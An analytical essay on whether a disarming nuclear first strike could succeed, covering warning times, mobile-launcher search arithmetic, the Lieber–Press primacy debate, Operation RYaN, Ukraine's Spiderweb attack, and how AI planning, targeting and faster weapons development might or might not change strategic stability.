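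In 2011, Chinese naval experts estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of China's land-based and airborne weapons would survive a nuclear first strike, compared with up to 90 percent of those at sea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on strategic stability* (2018). Naval experts have an interest in making submarines look good, and the estimate predates most of China's new missiles and its warning satellites.

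Once a launcher has dispersed, the attacker has to find it again, and the location is useful only for a short time. If the launcher can drive in any direction, the area it could have reached is:

area = π × (speed × time)²

| Time since the launcher was located | Distance at 40 km/h | Area it could be in | Stretch of road, if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 8 km | About 200 km² | 16 km |
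| 30 minutes | 20 km | About 1,260 km² | 40 km |

The first row is for a submarine-launched missile and the second for an ICBM. The ICBM's flight is two and a half times as long, which makes the area more than six times as large. The attacker also needs time to recognize the launcher, pass on its location and fire. If that takes ten minutes, the areas grow to about 680 and 2,230 square kilometres.

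Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead could destroy any launcher within an area of 30 square kilometres. Without that ten-minute delay, covering the whole area would take seven warheads per launcher for the short flight and 42 for the long one. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would need 700 or 4,200 warheads. The faster missiles are better for attacking the launchers, but the attacker also wants them for the silos and bomber bases.

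A parked launcher is easier to hit because the attacker's information about its location stays accurate, so an attacker might try to strike dispersed launchers while they are hiding. The victim's satellites would detect the missiles within about a minute, however, and an order to move could reach the crews while the warheads were still in flight. To hit a launcher that had moved, the attacker would have to keep tracking it and use a warhead that can correct its course on the way down, which ordinary ballistic warheads can't.

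Destroying the launchers early by other means, such as aircraft or saboteurs, would be much harder to hide than sinking a submarine. Launchers travel with other vehicles, and their crews can call for help, so headquarters would probably hear of the attack within minutes. In a conventional war, it might be less clear whether the attacker meant to hit nuclear weapons. Defense Priorities' *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear* (2024) points out that China mixes its conventional and nuclear missile forces, so American forces might hit nuclear weapons by accident.

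How well mobile launchers can be hidden also depends on the country. Decoys and camouflage are cheap, and Russia and China have large territories. North Korea is small and mountainous, with few roads, so its launchers may be closer to the last column of the table than to the one before it. Kelly (2026), in *A North Korean SSBN is an Advertent Escalation Risk*, expects that a missile submarine would therefore make North Korea's nuclear force considerably harder to destroy.

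## Could the preparations go unnoticed?

Launchers in garrison and submarines in port are easiest to destroy when the victim suspects nothing. But an attacker who wants weapons to arrive quickly usually has to move or load them beforehand, and the victim may notice. Shortening tactical warning therefore tends to increase strategic warning.

| Main weapon | Tactical warning | What the attacker must do beforehand |
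|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | About 29 minutes | Almost nothing visible |
| SLBMs fired from nearby waters | About 11 to 14 minutes | Send enough submarines forward, over days or weeks |
| Stealth bombers and cruise missiles | Possibly only minutes | Load the weapons, then take off up to 11 hours before the strike |

### A simulated attack on Russia

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the American political scientists Lieber and Press made the best-known case that a surprise attack could work. They argued that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear force, and gave the details in *The End of MAD?* (2006). MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

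Their argument depended on where Russia kept its weapons on an ordinary day. Russia's missile submarines had made about two patrols a year in total since 2000, down from 60 in 1990, and all nine were usually in port. If each patrol lasted two months, Russia had none on patrol for at least eight months of the year. The bombers were at two bases, and the mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons.

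Lieber and Press ran a computer model of an American attack on Russia, using standard unclassified formulas. They aimed the most accurate weapons at the hardest targets and the fastest weapons at the forces that could react most quickly. They also aimed at least one submarine warhead or cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, because they thought Russia could barely detect either. Russian radar coverage seemed to have a large gap facing the Pacific, so Lieber and Press assumed that Russian leaders would get virtually no warning.

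The simulated attack used 2,890 weapons against 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target, and had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. According to Lieber and Press, it would still have destroyed the whole force if American weapons had been 20 percent less accurate or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos had been 50 percent harder.

The reliability result is surprising. If each warhead fails independently 30 percent of the time, the expected number of targets that no working warhead reaches is at least:

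799 × 0.3^3.6 ≈ 10

Some of the targets may have been close enough together for one warhead to destroy several, which would help explain the difference. But all three tests varied the weapons or the silos, and none gave Russia more warning.

### Getting ready quietly

The attack would have used most of the weapons the United States could get ready. Lieber and Press later wrote that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would have remained for immediate use. If 350 remained, the attack would have used 2,890 of 3,240 warheads, or about 89 percent.

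James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School objected to this in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press. He pointed out that the model assumed the United States could bring its whole force to readiness without Russian satellites or spies noticing, while Russia stayed at its weakest. In his view, those assumptions predetermined the result.

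The submarine preparations would be the easier part to hide. American missile submarines made about 40 patrols a year, so one sailed roughly every nine days. If boats kept leaving on schedule and none returned, four extra boats would be at sea after about five weeks. Each departure would look normal, but anyone counting the submarines in port would find fewer than usual.

Bombers are harder to hide. They are no longer on constant alert, so ground crews would have to take nuclear weapons out of storage and load them. An exercise could provide cover, although a suspicious rival watches exercises closely. Wirtz also noted that the model seemed to let bombers fly more than one mission over several days, when the attack would no longer be a surprise.

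Cold War planners faced the same need on an even larger scale. According to *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen, 2006), American commanders had orders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets in each of four categories, including nuclear forces. The weapons normally on alert were not enough for this, so commanders would have had to ready more and launch nearly all of them before Soviet missiles arrived.

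### The replies

In *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), Podvig replied that Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension before any attack, which would give them time to disperse their forces and ready their command system. He also doubted that the mobile missiles never left their garrisons. Some evidence suggested that up to a quarter were supposed to be in the field in peacetime, though the real share might have been lower.

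Lieber and Press replied in the comments that a surprise attack out of nowhere was indeed very unlikely and that Russia would be less vulnerable if it alerted its forces. They claimed only that Russia's launchers were sometimes all in garrison at once, not that they never went out.

The two sides disagreed more sharply about the gap in radar coverage. When Podvig simulated launches from the same parts of the Pacific, Russian radars detected nearly all the missiles. He added in *Nuclear primacy again* (2006) that even if the gap existed, a radar near Moscow would detect a missile heading from the Pacific to the Dombarovsky ICBM base about 12 minutes before impact.

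Lieber and Press suggested that if Russia could detect the Pacific missiles, the United States could instead use them only against targets east of Moscow and attack the rest with stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles. This would give the radars less to detect, but the bombers would have to take off many hours before the submarines fired.

Blair and Chen agreed with Lieber and Press that Russia probably could not launch its missiles in time. But they thought it would be foolhardy for an American planner to rely on that, because Russia had practised launching on warning extensively and might be too late by only seconds or a few minutes. They also expected even Russia's run-down sensors to detect such a large attack early.

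American officials mostly disputed the claim that the United States wanted a first-strike capability. An assistant defense secretary said that cuts in the arsenal were inconsistent with such a policy. Podvig agreed that the United States had no deliberate policy of seeking one, but thought the capability was just as dangerous. Because the capability is there every day, a Russian officer looking for signs of attack can take warning only from a change in what American forces are doing.

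Wirtz made the most damaging objection, which is that the attacker has an opportunity in peacetime but no political reason to take such a risk. A crisis may give it a reason, but by then the victim will have alerted its forces. Lieber and Press answered that governments had taken enormous gambles in 1914 and 1941, and that no great power would choose to depend on its rival's lack of motive. Both sides seem right, since a Russian government would be unwise to leave its whole force exposed, even though an American president would have had very little reason to attack it.

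### What has changed since 2006

Lieber and Press expected Russia's new submarines to be late, and the first entered service only in 2013. Seven more had followed by 2025. Lieber and Press also reported predictions that Russia might have as few as 150 ICBMs by 2010, but it still has roughly 300, many of them on newer mobile launchers. Modern radars now cover Russia's eastern approaches.

The United States has fitted most of its submarine warheads with an improved fuse that makes them more effective against silos, as Lieber and Press said it would. But it retired its stealthy cruise missile in 2012, and by 2025 it had only about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed. To repeat the simulated attack with 2,890 weapons, it would first have to take more than a thousand out of reserve and load them onto missiles and bombers. That would take months and involve a great deal of activity at bases that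 Russia watches.

China's nuclear forces have changed the most. In 2006 China had 18 ICBMs that could reach the whole United States. It kept them unfuelled, with their warheads in storage, and fuelling one took about two hours. Lieber and Press thought an American first strike could succeed even after a Chinese alert, and expected this to remain true for a decade or more. China now has hundreds of warheads, loaded silos and warning satellites. It has reacted much more vigorously than Russia, as Press guessed it would in the 2006 discussion.

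*The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces newer studies on whether the United States could limit the damage from an enemy's nuclear forces by attacking them. Together, they suggest that its prospects of doing so are poor and getting worse.

### Looking for signs: Operation RYaN

In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The search was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet officers in Western capitals counted lit windows in defense ministries at night, watched the movements of senior officials and looked for unusual appeals for blood donors. In instructions to its London office, the KGB estimated that a strike might come seven to ten days after the preliminary decision to launch one.

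Much of what is known about these instructions comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. By his account, officers there did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming details anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears.

The KGB also used a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength, based on about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data. By 1984 it put Soviet power at 45 percent of American power. Such a comparison might suggest when Washington would be tempted to attack, but it could not show whether the United States was preparing an attack.

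In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised requesting and releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been serious, while some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

Because nobody was preparing an attack, RYaN cannot show whether its officers would have noticed real preparations. It does show how many false signs such a search can produce. Suppose the signs appear in nine out of ten real preparations and in one ordinary week in a hundred. With the earlier assumption of a one-in-a-million chance of attack on an ordinary day, or seven in a million over a week, the odds when the signs appear are:

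(0.000007 × 0.9) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1 to 1,600

In a severe crisis, with a one-in-a-thousand chance per day, the weekly chance is about 0.007. Innocent signs would also be more common, because both sides would be taking precautions. If they appeared in one week out of ten, the odds would be:

(0.007 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 1 to 16

Neither result would justify launching a missile, but either might justify moving some trucks and submarines.

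A victim can also see the preparations and fail to act. Germany massed about three million soldiers on the Soviet border in 1941, and Stalin still refused to believe an invasion was coming. Israel mobilized in May 1973 for an Egyptian attack that did not happen, then hesitated in October before Egypt attacked. An attacker could try to produce the same doubts by repeating an exercise until the other side stopped responding. But even an unconvinced government might take routine precautions that put a submarine out of the attacker's reach.

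### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine took Russia by surprise with an attack on several of its bomber bases. Ukraine's security service had hidden 117 small drones in trucks and had the trucks driven deep into Russia. President Zelensky said the operation, called Spiderweb, had taken more than 18 months to prepare. Drones struck four bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth, in the Russian Far East, failed when the truck caught fire.

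Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials reportedly estimated that about 20 had been hit and 10 destroyed.

Russia missed the preparations even though it had been at war for more than three years and knew that Ukraine wanted to destroy these bombers, which were firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. A country can expect attacks in general and still have no warning of a particular one. Ukraine had also placed the weapons near their targets, which removed the long flight that might have given the bases time to react.

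But Ukraine did not need every part of the plan to work. It hit four bases out of five and could reasonably call that a success. If an attacker had to hit 20 sites, with the same 80 percent chance at each, the chance of hitting them all would be:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1 percent

The targets were also unusually easy. Small drones can destroy bombers parked in the open, but not missiles in silos or submarines at sea. Ukraine was not trying to disarm Russia, whose missiles remained intact, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Spiderweb therefore gives no evidence about whether an attacker could prevent retaliation. It suggests that a state should not leave its bombers in the open and assume that it would see an attack coming.

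### How quickly a suspicious state can spoil the plan

Within hours, a government can send mobile launchers out of their garrisons, load bombers and move them to other airfields. Submarines that are ready to sail can leave within about a day, and others may need several days. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States sent bombers to dozens of other airfields, some of them civilian, and kept about one in eight of its B-52s in the air.

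Small steps could have ruined the attack that Lieber and Press modelled. At the time, a Russian regiment of mobile missiles had nine launchers with one warhead each, and a Delta IV submarine could carry 16 missiles with four warheads each. Sending out one regiment and one submarine would have moved:

9 × 1 + 16 × 4 = 73 warheads

The attacker would have had to find all of them again. Podvig wrote that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union wanted to be sure of delivering 200 warheads in retaliation, but that by the time he was writing, a chance of delivering any was enough to deter. The victim could gain that chance by sending a submarine to sea, which could be done within a day, while the attacker's preparations might take weeks.

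Raising the alert level helps only if it makes the weapons harder to destroy, and Lieber and Press gave two good reasons to doubt that it would. Russian submarine crews had so little practice that they might not stay hidden for long, and the United States was getting better at finding both submarines and mobile launchers.

Acting on strategic warning also carries a risk, because a rival may mistake precautions for preparations to attack. Lieber and Press feared that if China dispersed its nuclear forces during a war over Taiwan, the United States might be tempted to strike first. Russia Matters describes a group of Russian strategists who want their country to launch non-nuclear or limited nuclear strikes on NATO targets if an attack on Russia's vital interests seems imminent. If Moscow took that view, it might respond to strategic warning by attacking.

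In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), Podvig proposed that Russia and the United States keep all their forces at low readiness without revealing their alert status. An attacker could then never be sure how many weapons were ready to fire. But the arrangement would depend on secrecy, so neither side could check that the other was keeping to it.

### More than one nuclear opponent

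The problem is larger when the victim has nuclear-armed allies. By Pimpale's definition, an attacker gains a decisive advantage only if it disables all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A state that disarmed the United States would still have to worry about Britain and France, each of which keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. An attacker could not wait for a day when all of those submarines were in port, as one could have with Russia's in 2006.

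If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of disarming each of three countries, its chance of disarming all three is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A shared mistake could make the attacks fail together. The attacker would also have to prepare for all three attacks without alerting any of the countries.

Wirtz argued that attacking Russia alone would use up so much of the US arsenal that the United States might end up weaker than China, France or Britain. Lieber and Press replied that 350 warheads would be ready at once and more than 1,000 others would be usable within days. By their figures, the United States would still have been the strongest nuclear power. But during those days, its submarines' missiles would have been mostly spent and other nuclear states would have been on full alert.

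Those states might also fear that they were next. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, argues that deterrence among three powers is less stable than between two, because each may suspect that another would welcome a war between its rivals. Krepinevich, writing for the Hudson Institute, warns of a race among the United States, Russia and China to bring their forces to high alert, in which leaders might feel that events were controlling them. If one country readied its forces against a second, the third might ready its own, which would give the intended victim another sign that something was wrong.

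Third countries can also pass on what they see. In late 2021 and early 2022, the United States publicly warned Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and commercial satellite companies published pictures of the Russian troops. Several European governments doubted the invasion would come, as did Ukraine's for a time. Preparations for a nuclear strike would involve fewer people and vehicles and would be easier to hide, but the attacker would still have to deceive every country with good satellites and a reason to warn the victim.

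The missiles' flight paths make it hard to keep another nuclear power out of the attack itself. American ICBMs fired at China from their present silos would fly over Russia. Russian radars would detect them coming from the north, and Russian officers would have only minutes to work out that Russia was not the target.

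## What could AI planning change, and what could it not?

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to hide its preparations, find moving targets and coordinate thousands of weapons. These tasks all require processing a great deal of information, so some writers think advanced AI could make such a strike possible. But they often don't distinguish between three uses of AI, each of which affects a different part of the timing problem: planning and synchronising an attack with existing weapons, finding targets, and speeding up the invention and production of new weapons.

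| Part of the problem | AI that plans | AI that finds targets | AI that speeds up new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | No change | No change | Shorter, if the new weapons are faster or start closer |
| Detection delay | No change | No change | Longer, if the new weapons are harder to detect |
| Victim's decision time | No direct change | No direct change | Shorter, if the weapons arrive sooner |
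| Knowledge of locations | Uses what the attacker already knows | Much better, unless the victim deceives it | Better, with new sensors |
| Secrecy | Fewer people need to know | The victim may not notice | Large construction projects are hard to hide |

AI might also help an attacker break into warning and command networks, but the limits on cyber operations described earlier would still apply.

### A perfect timetable

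Even if an AI planner matched every existing weapon to the best target and every crew fired at exactly the right second, the attacker would still face the choice described earlier between giving every target 29 minutes of warning and leaving the silos intact for 18 minutes after the first explosions. No timetable could avoid both problems, because rescheduling a missile's launch does not shorten its flight.

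The attacker could leave the ICBMs out of the opening strike, but human planners thought of that decades ago. The number of submarines and the speed at which each can fire limit that plan.

Faster replanning would not help much once the attack began. If a missile failed at launch, AI could choose a substitute within seconds, but the substitute would still need 12 or 30 minutes to arrive.

AI planning could help in smaller ways. Tighter coordination might reduce fratricide, if the missiles arrived close enough to schedule. AI could also reduce the number of people who need to know the secret. If 500 planners each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. With 20 planners, it would be about 2 percent. But the attacker would still need crews to load the weapons and take the submarines to sea, and the victim could still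 watch what they did.

AI could also keep a plan up to date and notice the rare hours when every submarine was being tracked and every mobile launcher was in its garrison. But the attacker's weapons would already have to be in position, and its leader would have to decide to start a nuclear war before the opportunity passed.

### The tempo of the Iran war

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI-assisted targeting comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon used AI there to support intelligence analysis and planning. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of:

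24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.4 minutes per target

At that rate, the same force would strike about eight targets in the 12 minutes a submarine missile takes to arrive. The comparison is harsh, because the pace in Iran also depended on aircraft and bombs, and a nuclear attacker would have chosen its fixed targets long before. It is more relevant to mobile launchers, because the attacker would have to update their positions during the attack. Processing 100 launchers at 1.4 minutes each would take 140 minutes. More computers working in parallel could shorten that time, but the Iran campaign did not require the force to strike everything within a few minutes.

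The campaign could also succeed despite mistakes, because an air force that hits 950 of 1,000 targets can go back for the rest the next day. If a disarming nuclear strike missed 50 targets, the other side might retaliate with the surviving weapons before the attacker could strike again.

One of the strikes on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and treats the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI without checking the underlying intelligence. The cause is still in dispute. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale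 Imagery* (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, faster analysis would not have prevented the mistake, because it does not update old records. A disarming strike would be far more exposed to this problem, because a mobile missile launcher, unlike a school, can leave its recorded position within minutes.

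### Finding what moves

AI could still greatly help the search for mobile launchers. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. The United States could also train software on pictures of the launchers, since China parades many of them through Beijing.

In the earlier example of a moving launcher, the ten minutes spent recognizing it and passing on its position more than tripled the area it could be in when a submarine missile arrived. If AI cut those ten minutes to almost nothing, the attacker would need seven warheads per launcher instead of 23. The remaining uncertainty would come entirely from the missile's flight time, which better recognition would not shorten.

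Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that AI will give an attacker such a clear picture. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and analysts need a theory of what to ignore, which they can't get from the data alone. Second, each new piece of data has to fit with all the others, so the computing needed can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

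Lin points out that the second reason applies to the hardest possible cases. Ordinary ones may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Protein folding offers some support for Lin's caution. Simplified versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many real proteins well. But a country hiding mobile launchers, unlike a protein, can study what confuses the attacker's software and do more of it, pushing the attacker towards the hard cases.

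That makes deception the more convincing part of Geist's argument. He expects AI to help the side that is hiding at least as much as the side that is searching. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz 2025), explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. Lin adds that the defender knows its own forces best and can test its tricks against them in private, while the attacker has to guess.

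Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 10,000 other large trucks, and the attacker's software identifies each vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that it finds all 100 launchers is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

The software would also mistake about 100 ordinary trucks for launchers. If the defender added 500 decoys and half of them fooled the software, the attacker would have about 450 apparent launchers to hit. At seven warheads each, the attacker would need more than 3,100 warheads instead of 700.

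If better software reached 99.99 percent accuracy, the chance of finding every launcher would rise to 99 percent, and the software would mistake only one ordinary truck for a launcher. Decoys would then be the attacker's main obstacle, because their designers can keep changing them. The attacker would not know how well the newest decoys worked until after the strike.

The same contest would take place at sea. Winter-Levy notes that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers satellites more promising for finding submarines, using radar to detect their wakes or lasers to search below the surface, but concedes that they would reveal a submarine only temporarily. Tracking it continuously would require underwater drones, which a defender could look for in turn.

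### Buying time for the search

An attacker who could not find every weapon at once might try to stop the victim from responding while the search continued. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that even a large technological lead would probably not let an attacker destroy a whole command system, but that a decapitation strike might suppress decisions for minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt down the remaining weapons.

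This could work against silos. A half-hour delay would give ICBMs time to arrive, so the attacker would no longer need fast missiles for every silo. The delay would do less harm to the victim's bombers and mobile launchers, because their crews could still get away without an order to fire.

The extra hours would help against submarines only if the attacker could search extraordinarily fast, and an attacker who could do that would hardly need them. In the earlier example, the attacker needed three 30-day sweeps for a 95 percent chance of finding a particular boat. To do that in six hours, the attacker would have to complete each sweep in two hours, 360 times as fast. Finding all eight boats with the same confidence would take about five sweeps, so each would have to be 600 times as fast.

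According to the essay, a strike on the weapons alone has little chance of success, while a combination of decapitation, strikes and missile defense is more plausible but still too uncertain to justify the risk of striking first.

### Building a new arsenal

The boldest claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a couple of years would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and a lead of months might be enough. In this scenario, new sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

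Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. This is good evidence that better technology can produce a very lopsided victory. But the coalition had 6,000 minutes to win and could accept losing some tanks. Aschenbrenner also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. The three that got through would have been a catastrophe if they had carried nuclear warheads.

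The drones are a more serious challenge to the timing argument. Weapons already beside their targets have almost no flight time, as Ukraine showed in its attack on Russia's bomber bases. But the attacker would have to keep them hidden until the strike. If a million drones each had a one in 100,000 chance of being discovered, the victim would find about ten on average. It might not know what they were for, but it would have good reason to send submarines to sea if it found machines hidden around its missile silos.

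Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, reply to Aschenbrenner that nuclear weapons may be unusually hard for AI to disable, partly because they are so primitive. The weapons are not networked and need no computer to explode. Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could be right but warn against assuming that an AI can do anything, however difficult. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that drones sent to block missile launches would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. Both arguments concern early superintelligence and present arsenals. Neither rules out an invention that nobody has thought of, though nobody can assess such an invention without knowing what it is.

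### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale makes a more specific case that does not depend on superintelligence. In the June 2026 article, an attacker must do six things: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has kept these out of reach. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design and engineering work, and a country with a large lead could afford projects that its rival could not match.

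In the longer essay, Pimpale calls degrading launch on warning the "least AI-dependent" of the main steps, because the submarine missiles and other weapons for it already exist. Pimpale also considers this step insufficient, because some weapons would survive, and says that missile defense makes the scheme viable. Missile defense would reduce the number of weapons the attacker has to destroy in time, though it would not give the attacker any extra minutes.

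The amount of defense needed depends on what escapes. By Pimpale's count, the United States has 44 interceptors for defending against ICBMs, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead gives a 1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96 percent chance of stopping it, but that uses up all 44 on 11 warheads. One escaped submarine might carry 200. To have a better than 90 percent chance of stopping all 200, the attacker would need about ten interceptors for each:

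(1 − 0.45¹⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 93 percent

That comes to 2,000 interceptors, or 22,000 if each warhead travelled with ten decoys that the defense could not distinguish from it. The calculation also assumes that the interceptors fail independently, which would be false if they shared a design flaw.

In Pimpale's illustration, 22,000 interceptors would cost $220 billion at $10 million each, but only $2.2 billion at $100,000 each, which a superpower could easily afford. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI can lower costs that far.

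Pimpale predicts that costs will fall about tenfold, but the illustration requires a hundredfold fall. A tenfold fall would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, which is what the missile it is meant to stop costs, and the attacker would still need several interceptors for each warhead.

Even the tenfold cut looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to making and launching rockets. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching rockets to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale reasonably answers that some of this cost is also office work, and that some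 parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. Mass production would lower prices further, but metal, fuel and factory work would still cost money even if engineering were free.

Interceptors in orbit are also limited because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile launches. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number needed in orbit to be sure of stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 at more than 1,600. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. At the same ratio, the roughly 100,000 interceptors Pimpale imagines could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area. Stopping missiles with faster-burning engines would take more interceptors.

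The defender could also avoid the interceptors by delivering weapons in other ways. Winter-Levy mentions Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo and weapons smuggled into the attacker's territory.

How well missile defense has to work is partly a political question. Winter-Levy describes one school of thought, strong among academics, that sees little point in destroying 90 percent of an arsenal if the rest can still devastate the attacker. Another, which has long influenced American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A government that held the second view might be tempted by a far from perfect plan. Pimpale adds that very accurate, low-yield weapons could cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken the moral objection to a strike, but not the fear of retaliation.

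### The plan that nobody can test

An attacker can test many parts of a disarming strike by firing missiles at a test range, intercepting dummy warheads and checking whether software has correctly located a submarine. But it cannot test the whole plan against the actual enemy without starting the war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this one of the strongest reasons a president might refuse to act, even if an AI system indicated where every weapon was.

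Better AI would help with simulations, but only up to a point. Suppose an AI system calculates that a strike has a 99.9 percent chance of success, and the president thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system has missed something that would ruin the attack. The president's estimate of success should then be:

0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 95 percent

Improving the plan from 99.9 to 99.999 percent would hardly change the result. To change it much, the attacker would have to reduce the 5 percent, which covers unknowns such as a secret submarine base, an undisclosed arrangement for retaliation, or an unrecognized decoy. More computing helps with these only if the attacker has some evidence of them.

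A very capable AI could still earn a lot of trust. If it had correctly predicted the position of every submarine for two years, a president might reasonably lower the 5 percent. But that record would cover only ordinary days, and the victim may have saved its best deceptions for a war.

Leaders might also take the risk because they feared losing a race for advanced AI. Winter-Levy thinks leaders know what nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad losing that race would be. It is encouraging that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union, but its leaders then did not have to worry about a rival's AI overtaking them within months.

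### If AI progress outruns the defender

Most of the replies so far assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this might be wrong. They compare how fast AI progress turns into a usable military advantage with how fast a threatened state can adapt. If the attacker is faster, there is a dangerous period before the defender adapts.

Visible projects give the defender the most time. The Trump administration's estimate for building Golden Dome, its planned missile defense system, was three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. Pimpale puts the American lead in AI over China at seven months. If that lead stayed the same and an attacker needed three years to build its defenses, China would reach the level of AI that the United States had at the start:

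36 − 7 = 29 months before the system was finished

Pimpale expects the lead to widen as AI helps to improve AI, and thinks the leading country could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent another. On that view, the attacker would need two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more confident that China, which has its own AI industry, could keep an attacker uncertain long enough to strengthen its forces. It is less confident about Russia, which has a larger arsenal but little AI of its own, and about smaller nuclear powers. It considers Russia more likely to fall behind economically than to lose its weapons in a sudden strike.

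Pimpale's date of the mid-2030s may be too late for the software. The longer essay relied on tests in which AI could complete one-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability, and predicted multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hardware must still be built and tested, and Pimpale concedes that even unlimited intelligence would eventually have to wait for experiments. If a ten-year weapons program includes four years of building and physical testing, it would still take four years even if AI did everything else instantly, unless AI also found a way to speed up or avoid that work.

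The most worrying period of vulnerability would come from better analysis of data that a state already collects. Such an advance would require no new factories or satellites, and Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not know it had happened. If software suddenly made submarines easy to find in existing recordings, the defender could be vulnerable for months while believing itself safe, and sending out more submarines would not help much.

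Even then, the flight-time gap would remain, because software that finds submarines does not make missiles faster. The attacker would also need enough ships and weapons in place to act on the discovery. Winter-Levy expects governments to take much longer to change their plans, training and military organizations than to acquire a new technology. But the victim would be less protected than it is now, because it would depend on silos and launchers that have only minutes to respond.

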